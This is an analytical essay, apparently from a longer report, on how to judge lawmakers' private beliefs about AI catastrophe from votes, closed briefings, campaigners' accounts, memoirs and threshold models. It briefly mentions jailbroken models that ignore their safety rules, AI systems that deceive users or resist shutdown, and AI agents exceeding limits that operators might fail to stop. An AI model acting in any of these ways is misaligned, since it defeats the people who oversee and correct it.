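Others think a ban is the wrong tool. George Whitesides, a co-chair of the new House caucus on AI safety, wants guardrails to "reduce the most serious risks", and told Newsweek that Congress doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and banning AI altogether (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress can regulate the industry at all, because he believes technology executives write the laws and fund the politicians. Someone who shared his view could be very afraid of AI and still expect any bill to entrench the companies that build it.

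The objection about China is different, because it can make a ban look dangerous to the very people who fear superintelligence most. Take an invented legislator who thinks that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10% if an American company built it first and 15% if a Chinese one did. Without a ban, she expects the Americans to win the race in 80% of cases and the Chinese in the other 20%. Her estimate of the total risk is

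0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%

Suppose she thinks that if the United States alone bans superintelligence, there is a 90% chance that China builds it and a 10% chance that nobody does. The risk is then 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%, and she votes no because she believes in the danger. A colleague who disagrees with her only about China, and puts the chance that it builds superintelligence at 60%, gets a risk of 9% and votes yes. The vote changes from yes to no when that chance reaches about 73%.

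Supporters of a ban can answer that it would also slow Chinese developers if they learn from American ones, or that an international agreement would remove the problem. Newsweek reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, though he thought that unlikely. He preferred strong domestic regulation, with export controls on chips to slow China down.

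A roll call doesn't distinguish legislators who vote no for reasons like these from those who think the whole subject is absurd. If Congress ever votes on the Sanders–Casar bill, the speeches explaining the no votes will be more useful than the count. A member who says "this would only help Beijing" has at least treated superintelligence as something that could be built, although someone who has never thought about it could use the same sentence as a convenient excuse.

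## Closed meetings, unnamed sources and memoirs

Votes and speeches show what politicians are willing to say in public. Accounts of closed meetings, quotations from unnamed sources and the recollections of former officials might get closer to private belief, because people speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published. But these sources include only what someone chose to pass on.

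### How to weigh an account of a private conversation

Five questions help in judging such an account:

- Was the person telling it in the room?
- Who benefits if people believe it?
- Did anyone record the conversation at the time?
- Does a second source agree, without having relied on the first?
- Could later events have changed how the teller remembers it?

The last question matters because people who know how events turned out tend to remember having expected that outcome. An official who describes in 2027 what they feared in 2023 will know about the break-in at Hugging Face, and may sincerely remember a vague unease as a fear of rogue agents.

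Likelihood ratios show how much a source's stake in the story matters. Suppose campaigners report alarm after 90% of their meetings with lawmakers who are alarmed and, because politeness is easy to mistake for concern, after 60% of their meetings with lawmakers who are not. The ratio is 1.5, so a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that a particular lawmaker was alarmed should raise that to 39% after a campaigner reports it. The same report from a second witness who judged independently and just as accurately would raise it to 49%, but a newspaper repeating the first campaigner's story would leave it at 39%.

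A report that goes against the teller's interest is much stronger evidence than one that serves it. If campaigners admit 30% of the time that a lawmaker shrugged when that happened, and wrongly say so 3% of the time when it didn't, their report is 10 times as likely when the lawmaker shrugged as when the lawmaker did not.

### The roundtable of 16 April 2026

A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee met executives, academics and other experts on 16 April 2026 to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reproduces a news report on the meeting. The reporter named eight members and quoted several of them at length, so they were speaking on the record, although the headline's mention of angst and "fears of 'destruction'" makes the report sound like a leak from a private meeting. "Quietly" seems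 to mean that few people were paying attention, since the rest of Congress was busy with surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

| Member | What the member raised |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers giving sensitive government data to chatbots |
| William Timmons (Republican) | Whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness |
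| John McGuire (Republican) | AI systems stopping US forces from taking lethal action, on moral grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI in the war with Iran, its use of energy and its effect on the climate |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | A "revolution" if Congress does not prepare for AI's effects |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Congress failing to set guardrails, so that in ten years "the house is on fire" |
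| Eric Burlison (Republican) | What congressional districts should do to attract AI firms |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" |

Only Crane clearly talked about catastrophe. Frost may have had one in mind, but a house on fire could stand for almost any disaster, and he also talked about AI curing diseases. The revolution Min mentioned sounds like political unrest. According to the report, many members also worried about Anthropic's Mythos model because of its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies.

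McGuire's concern is the hardest to classify. He worried that AI would prevent killing, so it would be a mistake to count him among the members afraid of AI catastrophe. But a weapon that refuses an order is a mild form of loss of control, because its commanders can't direct it.

Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed, "in any way", that destruction might result. He may have asked because the possibility troubled him or because he wanted the experts to dismiss it. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then urged the government to fund research on AI safety.

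This account does well on most of the tests. The quotations come from named people who could have complained about them, and the report is dated the same day. Newsday published the same text, so it doesn't independently confirm the quotations, but there is little reason to doubt them. The report's summary is weaker. It describes each lawmaker as airing anxieties, although Burlison admiringly compared one company's factories to *Star Trek*, and the plural "fears" in the headline rests mainly on one member's question.

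### Closed sessions in Congress

Senators have held closed meetings on AI. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, arranged three briefings for all senators and nine AI Insight Forums during the 2023–2024 Congress. Outsiders depend on participants' accounts of what happened in them.

One of those participants was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which later supported the survey of national security practitioners. He was among 23 experts invited to the second forum. In the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, he praised the meeting's bipartisan spirit but said Congress had to "walk the walk and pass the laws". He was in the room and spoke to the paper that week, so his account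 is neither hearsay nor shaped by hindsight. But he had an obvious stake in the issue, and "bipartisan spirit" describes how the senators treated one another, which doesn't show whether they were worried about catastrophe or about other risks such as deepfakes.

Tegmark was due to return three years later. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 9 September that Bernie Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing for senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the private, one-hour session was planned for 16 September with three speakers: Tegmark, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

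Three days after the briefing, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported Tegmark's view that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. In the interview, Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US food and drug regulator. He may well have been right that concern was spreading, since dozens of members had publicly called for action the week before. But a campaigner who wants a new regulator has reason to say that support is growing, because politicians prefer to join causes that are winning. The senators who came had also chosen to spend an hour on AI's dangers at Sanders's invitation, so even an accurate description of them would reveal little about the rest of the Senate.

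FLI exists partly to get AI rules written, so The Next Web's description of the speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes them may be true only of their finances. The Next Web also observes that a private meeting removes some of the pressure to perform for cameras, but it leaves no public record either. If a senator told Hinton that he was exaggerating, the public would learn of it only if someone in the room repeated it, and neither Sanders nor the speakers had much reason to.

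Other closed briefings in 2026 had little to do with extinction. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic met a House committee to discuss models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The week before, members had attended a briefing on "jailbroken" models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, said that partnerships with industry helped the government stay ahead of threats and of China. His statement is a public position written for a reporter, but the choice of topic is informative. The companies' briefing was about what hostile people might do with AI, which was also the leading concern in the survey of national security practitioners.

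### What ControlAI's briefers heard

The fullest accounts of private conversations with legislators come from the people who asked them to support ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. García Martínez wrote one in May 2025, after briefing just over 70 UK parliamentarians, and another in 2026, after 140 briefings. She was present, took notes at the time, and wrote during the campaign, so her accounts pass three of the five tests. But because she wrote both, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

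Many parliamentarians evidently began with no view about losing control of AI. In the later account, García Martínez reports that they were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. A year earlier, she had described the same misunderstanding as a belief that if a system behaves in a certain way, somebody must have programmed it to. People who believe that have little reason to fear that AI will escape human control, because they would expect the programmer responsible to correct the fault. If she is right, a survey that asked these parliamentarians about loss of control before their briefings would mostly have recorded guesses.

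Some objected. One parliamentarian said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, "the board will stop it". Others doubted that a state unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage anything as powerful as advanced AI. A staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". These remarks are among the most credible in either account, because a campaigner gains little by inventing them. They also reflect quite different beliefs. The parliamentarian trusted companies to prevent a disaster, while those who doubted the state may have accepted the danger but thought nothing could be done about it. The staffer doubted that the technology was powerful.

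Another parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" and added that one could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". The parliamentarian seems to have taken the problem seriously enough to want a task, but may only have been politely hurrying the meeting along. In response, García Martínez began mentioning practical steps earlier in her briefings, including supporting the campaign. A parliamentarian who signs after asking what to do may be grateful for something small and definite to do about an overwhelming problem, or may just want to end the conversation pleasantly.

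García Martínez acknowledges that it is hard to tell what parliamentarians think, because they are "typically polite and non-confrontational" and won't say that they think the idea is stupid. She looks instead for tangible signs of approval, such as an offer to introduce a colleague or sponsor an event, and regards support for the statement as the most important sign. This is sensible, but it makes her judgement of what people thought in private depend heavily on what they then did in public. Her impression that the briefings went well is therefore not separate evidence from ControlAI's count of signatures.

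She also writes that her frantic note-taking made one parliamentarian uneasy, perhaps because they had said something they did not want widely shared. That remark might have been more revealing than anything in the two accounts, and she was right not to publish it. A briefer who needs politicians to trust her will leave out the most candid things they tell her, whether they express concern about AI catastrophe or doubt about it. She found staffers more forthcoming, and they often told her directly which arguments failed.

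### Little difference by party

Labour and Conservative politicians generally didn't react to the briefings as differently as García Martínez had expected. A background in computing, earlier work on technology law or even a child with a job in the industry made more difference to a meeting than party did, and sometimes seniority did too.

However, she was comparing how the meetings felt, and ControlAI's list of supporters includes about 6% of the Labour MPs elected in 2024 and about 2.5% of the Conservatives. Labour's manifesto promise made the request easier for its own MPs to accept. The gap could also reflect which MPs ControlAI managed to meet.

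American evidence appears to contradict her. NOTUS found a clear consensus among Republicans in Congress for light regulation, and a "philosophical chasm" between the parties that President Trump had widened. But that study covered attitudes to AI in general, in a country where the president had taken a position on the issue. Legislators from two parties can be equally surprised by a briefing on superintelligence and still disagree about whether the government should regulate chatbots. ControlAI also tells every party the same thing and meets only legislators who accept an invitation, which would make the parties seem more alike in its meetings than they are.

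### The teller's interest and the missing meetings

ControlAI needs donors, volunteers and more politicians, and all three are easier to attract if the briefings seem to work. García Martínez's second account argues at length that AI safety needs more advocates. The newest account, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), is a recruitment appeal. Ishual, who leads ControlAI's work in Canada, has given more than 200 briefings to over 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, and reports that more than 40 now publicly support the Canadian statement. Someone trying to persuade readers that they would be good at this work has a strong incentive to focus on the lawmakers who said yes.

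The totals also need careful reading. ControlAI says that it has briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff", but only 18 of them were members, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Andrea writes that the organisation briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, which measures its effort but not how the parliamentarians responded.

Briefers can report honestly and still give a false impression, because they are more likely to write about memorable meetings. Suppose that 20 of 140 meetings end with a legislator visibly shaken and the other 120 with polite thanks. If the briefer describes a quarter of the striking meetings and one in 40 of the others, the published account will include five shaken legislators and three who were merely polite. A reader would conclude that most legislators were shaken, when only 14% were.

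ControlAI could largely fix this by publishing an anonymous log with one line for every meeting, including those where nothing happened. García Martínez already carries a notebook. A log that gave each person's party, main objection and whether they signed would show how common the "chicken recipes" view was. About two-thirds of the people in the first 70 meetings did not sign, and readers know the opinions of only a few of them.

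García Martínez also says she needs much more evidence to change a message she cares deeply about than to change a minor one. This helped her persist when people predicted that nobody would sign, but it is a drawback in a witness, because someone who has learned to discount discouraging reactions will probably also say less about them when describing what politicians think.

A briefer may also misjudge what a listener has understood. Axios points out that when AI researchers cite a 10% chance of doom, they may mean that they are enormously uncertain about a new technology. People outside the laboratories hear the number like a 10% chance that their plane will crash. A legislator could leave a briefing far more frightened than the briefer is, or could dismiss the number as a figure of speech.

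### Unnamed sources before and after Coxon's warning

Journalists who cover Congress have less at stake than campaigners in whether ControlAI succeeds, so their reports from September 2026 are a useful check on the campaigners' accounts. The reports also show how quickly the mood in Congress could change.

For *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, published on 4 September, Irwin (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill whether Congress might respond to that summer's incidents. The usual answer was "I'll tell you if I have something", which she took to mean no. Twenty representatives had asked the Speaker for open hearings, but an unnamed staffer said such requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing. The Senate was away, the House was about to leave for the midterm campaign, and members in town were dealing with a budget bill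 and a war.

Four days later Jacob Coxon published his warning, and by 10 September Gold (2026) was reporting in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that some lawmakers had been "jolted awake". Her unnamed sources said that the bill under negotiation between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. People involved in a negotiation have a reason to say that theirs is the only viable bill, because telling a reporter so can help make it true. Readers can't tell whether Gold's sources were involved in this one.

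Both reports are mainly about salience. A staffer who brushed Irwin off on 4 September may have found AI terrifying but expected nothing to happen before the election. A senator who was "jolted awake" a week later might have been responding to the number of calls from constituents. Both reports could therefore be accurate even if lawmakers' beliefs hardly changed, although some lawmakers probably did change their minds. Two days before the Senate briefing, Gold and Wu found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the resulting law would let the industry police itself. This also fits with Tegmark's view that concern was breaking through, because politicians can agree that a danger is serious and still disagree widely about the remedy.

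The senior lawmaker's anonymous statement to Solender that Coxon was wrong is better evidence of belief. The lawmaker was giving their own opinion, within days of the event, and could not win votes by it. Anonymity also left them free to agree with Coxon. But this was one lawmaker, chosen by a reporter who needed a sceptical voice for the story, and an unnamed source may still want to calm colleagues or influence a bill.

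Two articles that cite unnamed sources may also rely on the same person. One aide who speaks to three reporters can make a view seem widespread, and readers cannot tell how many different people the articles cite.

### Recollections from the Biden White House

In the autumn of 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. In the film, an AI called "the Entity" sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

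The anecdote is weak evidence that a film about a rogue AI frightened the president into regulating. Fortune (2023) noted that the order had been in preparation for months and that it was unclear when Biden saw the film, which had come out in July. Reed said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" in official meetings, a remark The Independent also reported. The examples that followed were fake images of Biden and his dog, and AI's ability to write bad poetry. Biden could have been alarmed by fake images of himself without expecting AI to kill anyone. The film is the only part of the account that involves an AI out of control, and Reed did not claim that Biden thought it realistic.

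Reed worked closely with Biden and told the story at the time, so hindsight is not much of a problem. But he was promoting the order, which gave him an interest in portraying Biden as a president who had grasped the danger. Fortune and The Independent both drew on his interview with the Associated Press, so their agreement confirms only that Reed said these things.

Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the same White House, gave an interview to the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025, two months after leaving office. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". It would arrive after the administration left office, he said, and the next team would have to deal with it. Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably appear before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what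 to do about AGI*.

That is a belief about capability, and much of the interview seems to have been about economic and military competition. In The Ezra Klein Show's chapter list, the race against China takes up about 22 minutes, AI safety and its opponents about 18, and jobs and workers 11 or 12. The title is also too strong, because it was one former adviser who said that AGI was coming, and his "we" may have covered a few colleagues or most of the senior staff.

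Buchanan had approached Klein and was trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take AGI more seriously. He had already left government, so he probably believed what he said about AGI. His description of the administration as "building a foundation" deserves more caution, because people tend to describe unfinished work this way once they have left it, and the phrase makes a series of separate decisions sound like a plan. Reed described Biden's reactions to what Biden had been shown and said nothing about preparing for AGI, so his account does not confirm Buchanan's description.

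Both men served the same president, so their recollections can't show what leaders in London or Brussels thought, and they are less detailed than a good political diary. A memoir by Rishi Sunak would be especially interesting because his government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. He would have reasons to present himself as far-sighted if AI has caused serious harm by the time he writes, and to play down his fears if it has not. A diary entry from 2023 that estimated the risk numerically would be better evidence than a chapter written years later, and a colleague's diary could show whether he expressed similar views at the time.

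## How public statements differ from private belief

A politician may fear an AI catastrophe and keep quiet, or warn of one without much fear. When observers count worried legislators from public statements, these two errors can cancel out. Suppose 30 of 100 legislators privately fear a catastrophe. If 20 of them stay silent and 15 of the others warn of one, observers will count 25 worried legislators. That is close to the true total, but the observers will be wrong about 35 people.

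### Reasons to say less

Fear of ridicule is the simplest reason for officials to keep their concerns about AI private. The best-documented case comes from Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In mid-2025 he was seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that most elected officials had declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would yet endorse it publicly.

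Soares wanted readers to believe that politicians were ready to listen, and he could not share details of his private conversations. Private praise does not commit a politician to anything and may only be politeness. A legislator who refused to endorse the book might have feared mockery, but might equally have agreed that superintelligence was dangerous and disliked the remedy it proposed.

People with less to lose were more forthcoming. Soares recalls approaching only seven national security professionals, five of whom gave strong praise. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* lists endorsements from several former officials, including Fiona Hill, who had worked on the National Security Council. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later co-wrote the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, recommended serious consideration of the book's proposals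 but wrote that he was "skeptical" that AI's current trajectory would lead to extinction. His endorsement is unusually good evidence of belief because he stated his disagreement as well as his support.

Republicans also have a party line to consider, since President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and whom to oppose. This pressure is documented, but no Republican appears to have admitted toning down a warning because of it.

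Many Republicans may be no more worried in private than they are in public. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans in late September dismissing apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology but deeply distrust the largest companies that make it, and someone who distrusts Anthropic has a sincere reason to doubt what its employees say. A Republican who has said nothing about catastrophic risk could privately believe in it, but could just as well be a sceptic whom no reporter has asked.

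### Election money

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new $100 million political network, Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2025). The network is built around super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. ControlAI's later warning of up to $200 million covered two new super PACs.

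The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how such a network could influence a legislature. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, using it against candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Most politicians never face the advertisements, but seeing what happens to someone who does is enough to influence them.

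In 2026 Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours tighter rules, spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country. Sledge found that $21.3 million of it, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Bores. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), one observer said a major aim of such spending was "sending a message to other candidates". Bores lost, and in concession remarks carried by WYSU (2026) he said the "AI oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid to stand up to them.

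According to *The Influence Machine*, an article on Substack, advertisers on Leading the Future's side accused Bores of enabling immigration raids because he had once worked for the software company Palantir. They did not rely on arguments about AI, and evidently doubted that voters would punish him for wanting safety rules. Other politicians could still conclude that taking a position on AI might bring an expensive attack on an unrelated weakness.

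It is much harder to show that the money silenced anyone. *The Influence Machine* repeats a claim that members of Congress were being advised not to take pro-safety positions. Its source is a post on the forum LessWrong that cites unnamed policy contacts in Washington, so the claim is third-hand at best. Even if members received that advice, nobody has shown how many followed it.

The threat probably weakened as the year went on. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' combined spending at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, or 40% of the planned $200 million, though some of the planned money may have gone to state races or non-profit advertising.

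Most of the combined crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost. White argues that crypto groups' influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which the election damaged. If the same fear kept members quiet about AI, some of them should become more outspoken in 2027. Democrats will have other reasons to speak once they control both chambers, so Republicans in competitive seats would be the cleaner test.

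Campaign spending can also reward politicians for sounding worried. Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, announced a $15 million project to help Republicans in the midterms. Axios reported that it included more than $7 million of advertising for conservatives who support AI regulation, among them Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. Hawley had been criticising AI companies long before the project, so the advertising doesn't explain his views, but it might encourage a colleague with no settled opinion to express concern.

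### Reasons to say more

No politician appears to have admitted exaggerating a fear of extinction. The evidence that some politicians overstate this fear comes from motives and circumstances, which can be strong evidence without proving that any particular person was insincere.

One motive for sounding alarmed about AI in public is to win votes. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, cited in *The Influence Machine*, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% a year earlier. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to data centres helped shape key races. A candidate who sounds alarmed about AI in general can appeal both to people worried about their electricity bills and to those worried about superintelligence. Greg Landsman, who had complained about data centres before Jacob Coxon's warning, may be an example.

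Press attention is another motive. Three days after Coxon's post, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers wanted rules. Solender and The Korea Daily both reported Anna Paulina Luna's request for a special session of Congress. A member who thought the evidence was unclear and wanted to read more would have given reporters much less to quote.

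That week also produced the clearest documented gap between public and private views, and the lawmaker involved was a sceptic. The ranking member, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, was a Democrat, like most of the members then calling for urgent action. This lawmaker may have kept quiet in public to avoid annoying colleagues or looking complacent to voters. A researcher who assumed that social pressure hides only fear would have missed this case.

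Courtesy matters most in private meetings. ControlAI's briefers found British parliamentarians too polite to call an idea stupid, and the members of Congress who praised Soares's book may have been equally polite. In MIRI's essay, Soares describes a similar objection: people sometimes tell him that elected officials are probably just saying what they know their supporters want to hear.

Finally, a politician can use the danger to support another aim. Hawley told Quartz that AI companies were "replaying what they did with social media" by flooding Congress with money and lobbyists. He had fought the social media companies for years, so warnings about AI give him a new argument against a familiar opponent. Bernie Sanders's attacks on "AI oligarchs" similarly fit his older campaign against concentrated wealth. Such fears may still be sincere, since a person who already distrusts powerful companies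 might find it easier to believe that they are building something dangerous.

Politicians who stress China tend to use it as a reason not to slow down. A politician could also exaggerate the danger of superintelligence to argue that America must build it first, but there seems to be no clear example. In an interview quoted in MIRI's essay, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Soares found it encouraging that Vance had engaged with the question, while some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on racing. The answer is consistent with either view, because Vance didn't indicate how likely he thought a loss of control was.

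### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of the gap between public statements and private belief to explain why revolutions surprise people. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) describes people who have come to dislike their government but hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. Each person who hides that wish makes the opposition look weaker, which gives everyone else a reason to hide theirs. A government can therefore seem unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Some people then dare to join it, which makes it larger still, and the government's support collapses.

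Kuran's theory needs some care when applied to AI, because it concerns what people want rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. A legislator who hides a wish for strict rules may be worried about jobs rather than catastrophe. Speaking openly can also send a dissident under a dictatorship to prison, whereas a member of Congress risks an awkward interview or a hostile advertisement. Smaller penalties should make concealment less common, though a legislator who has never thought much about AI would need little discouragement to stay quiet.

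In the standard case of pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something, behave as if they accept it, and mistakenly assume that the others are sincere. The psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in a 1931 book on students' attitudes. Psychologists later found the pattern among college students, who were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed their classmates were.

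Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can occur separately. If every legislator hid a fear of AI but knew that the others were hiding it too, there would be preference falsification without pluralistic ignorance. If 300 legislators were moderately worried but too busy with the budget to mention it, none would be falsifying their preferences, but each might wrongly conclude that the others did not care, which would be pluralistic ignorance.

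At a dinner described in MIRI's essay, Soares urged guests who were concerned about AI to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would begin building better versions of itself, perhaps within three years, and that the resulting superintelligence would wipe humanity "completely off the map". If Soares judged the guests correctly, they had hidden their main fear from someone who shared it. But the official knew who was at the table and may have told them what they wanted to hear.

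### Ten legislators and one changed threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behaviour can reveal little about its members. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. He used the example of 100 people who might riot, but ten legislators who might speak about AI catastrophe are enough to illustrate the argument.

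Suppose each of ten legislators has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before that legislator will. The threshold is 0 for the first legislator, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third. This continues until all ten have spoken.

If the legislator with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first legislator would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers would fall from ten to one.

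Two legislatures with similar private beliefs about AI catastrophe can differ widely in how many members voice concern publicly. A journalist would probably describe a worried legislature if many members spoke, and a lone eccentric if only one did. Granovetter made the same point with imaginary newspaper reports about two crowds, and concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

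The process can also be written as an equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has spoken by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

At each step, people who are still silent speak if the current number of speakers has reached their threshold. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody else's threshold has been reached.

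The result also holds when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people end up speaking if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all 100 do if it is 13. The average legislator is equally cautious in both cases, but the wider curve includes a few more who are willing to speak early.

A legislator's threshold can reflect more than belief. A legislator may speak first because they strongly fear AI, hold a safe seat, or enjoy attention. Someone with a threshold of 9 may be terrified of AI but close to losing a primary. The model can also explain almost any outcome after the event, since a researcher can always suppose that the thresholds were arranged to produce it. Testing the model would require measuring the thresholds beforehand, or at least knowing who acted when.

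### The prediction that nobody would sign

When ControlAI first showed its draft statement to several staffers and MPs, all of them said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since done so. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, with people close to Parliament underestimating how many colleagues were privately worried.

Several other explanations do not assume that anyone was hiding worry. The staffers may have judged their colleagues' views correctly in 2024, and those views may have changed later because of 45-minute briefings and two years of alarming news. ControlAI says many parliamentarians were unfamiliar with the subject when it first met them, which suggests that its campaign often created beliefs rather than revealing existing ones.

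The staffers may also have misjudged the text. They reacted to a single word, but signatories don't have to make the claim about extinction themselves. Some staffers may have been politely refusing, since "nobody will sign this" is easier to tell a visitor than "I won't sign this".

The prediction that nobody would sign was also closer to right than it sounds. The signatories make up about 7% of the members of the UK's legislatures, so a prediction that hardly anybody would sign would have been nearly right, and "nobody" may have been a loose way of saying that. ControlAI has reason to repeat a story in which it proved the doubters wrong, and it has not published how many people it asked.

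Asking the same people both "Would you sign this?" and "How many of your colleagues would?" could have separated these explanations. If 30% had said they would sign, while guessing on average that 2% of their colleagues would, that would have been good evidence of pluralistic ignorance. If both figures had been close to zero, the later signers would have to have changed their minds, faced different incentives or come to understand the text better.

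### Cautious practitioners and a Pentagon in a hurry

The national security practitioners who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's survey in confidence leaned towards caution, at least according to the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report. In the foreword, Shanahan and his co-author described a gap between the community's judgement and its institutions' actions. The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, by contrast publicly favours speed. In a memo of 9 January setting out the department's AI strategy, the secretary told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

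AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. The memo does not define the word, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about deployment speed. The rest of the strategy also clearly prioritizes speed. Officials must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by law, and leaders must approach risk "as if we were at war".

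The survey and the memo reflect the views of different people, so comparing them can't show that officials privately fear AI and publicly follow orders, though some may. Survey respondents included former officials, diplomats, academics and technical experts, while the memo came from one political appointee. The two could differ because the community favours caution and its current leader sincerely favours speed.

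The survey and the memo are also about different choices. The foreword refers to the balance between speed and safety in developing AI, while the memo covers how quickly the armed forces should adopt models that companies have already released. An officer could want Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and still want American troops to have the best model available, particularly if China's troops might get it first.

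The sentence in the memo compares two risks without giving the size of either. Someone who thought poorly aligned systems carried a 5% chance of disaster could agree with it if they put the danger of falling behind at 10%. Respondents to the survey might not have objected much to it. They ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat, and 54% believed AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that it depended entirely on implementation, while 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Someone who believes it depends on implementation could support fast deployment if it were done well.

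The Decoder reports that the Navy adopted the same trade-off in its later strategy, but this adds little evidence about private belief because a service is expected to follow the department's policy. The Pentagon's generative AI platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 when it opened in December 2025. Staff took up the tools quickly, but those figures don't measure what users feared.

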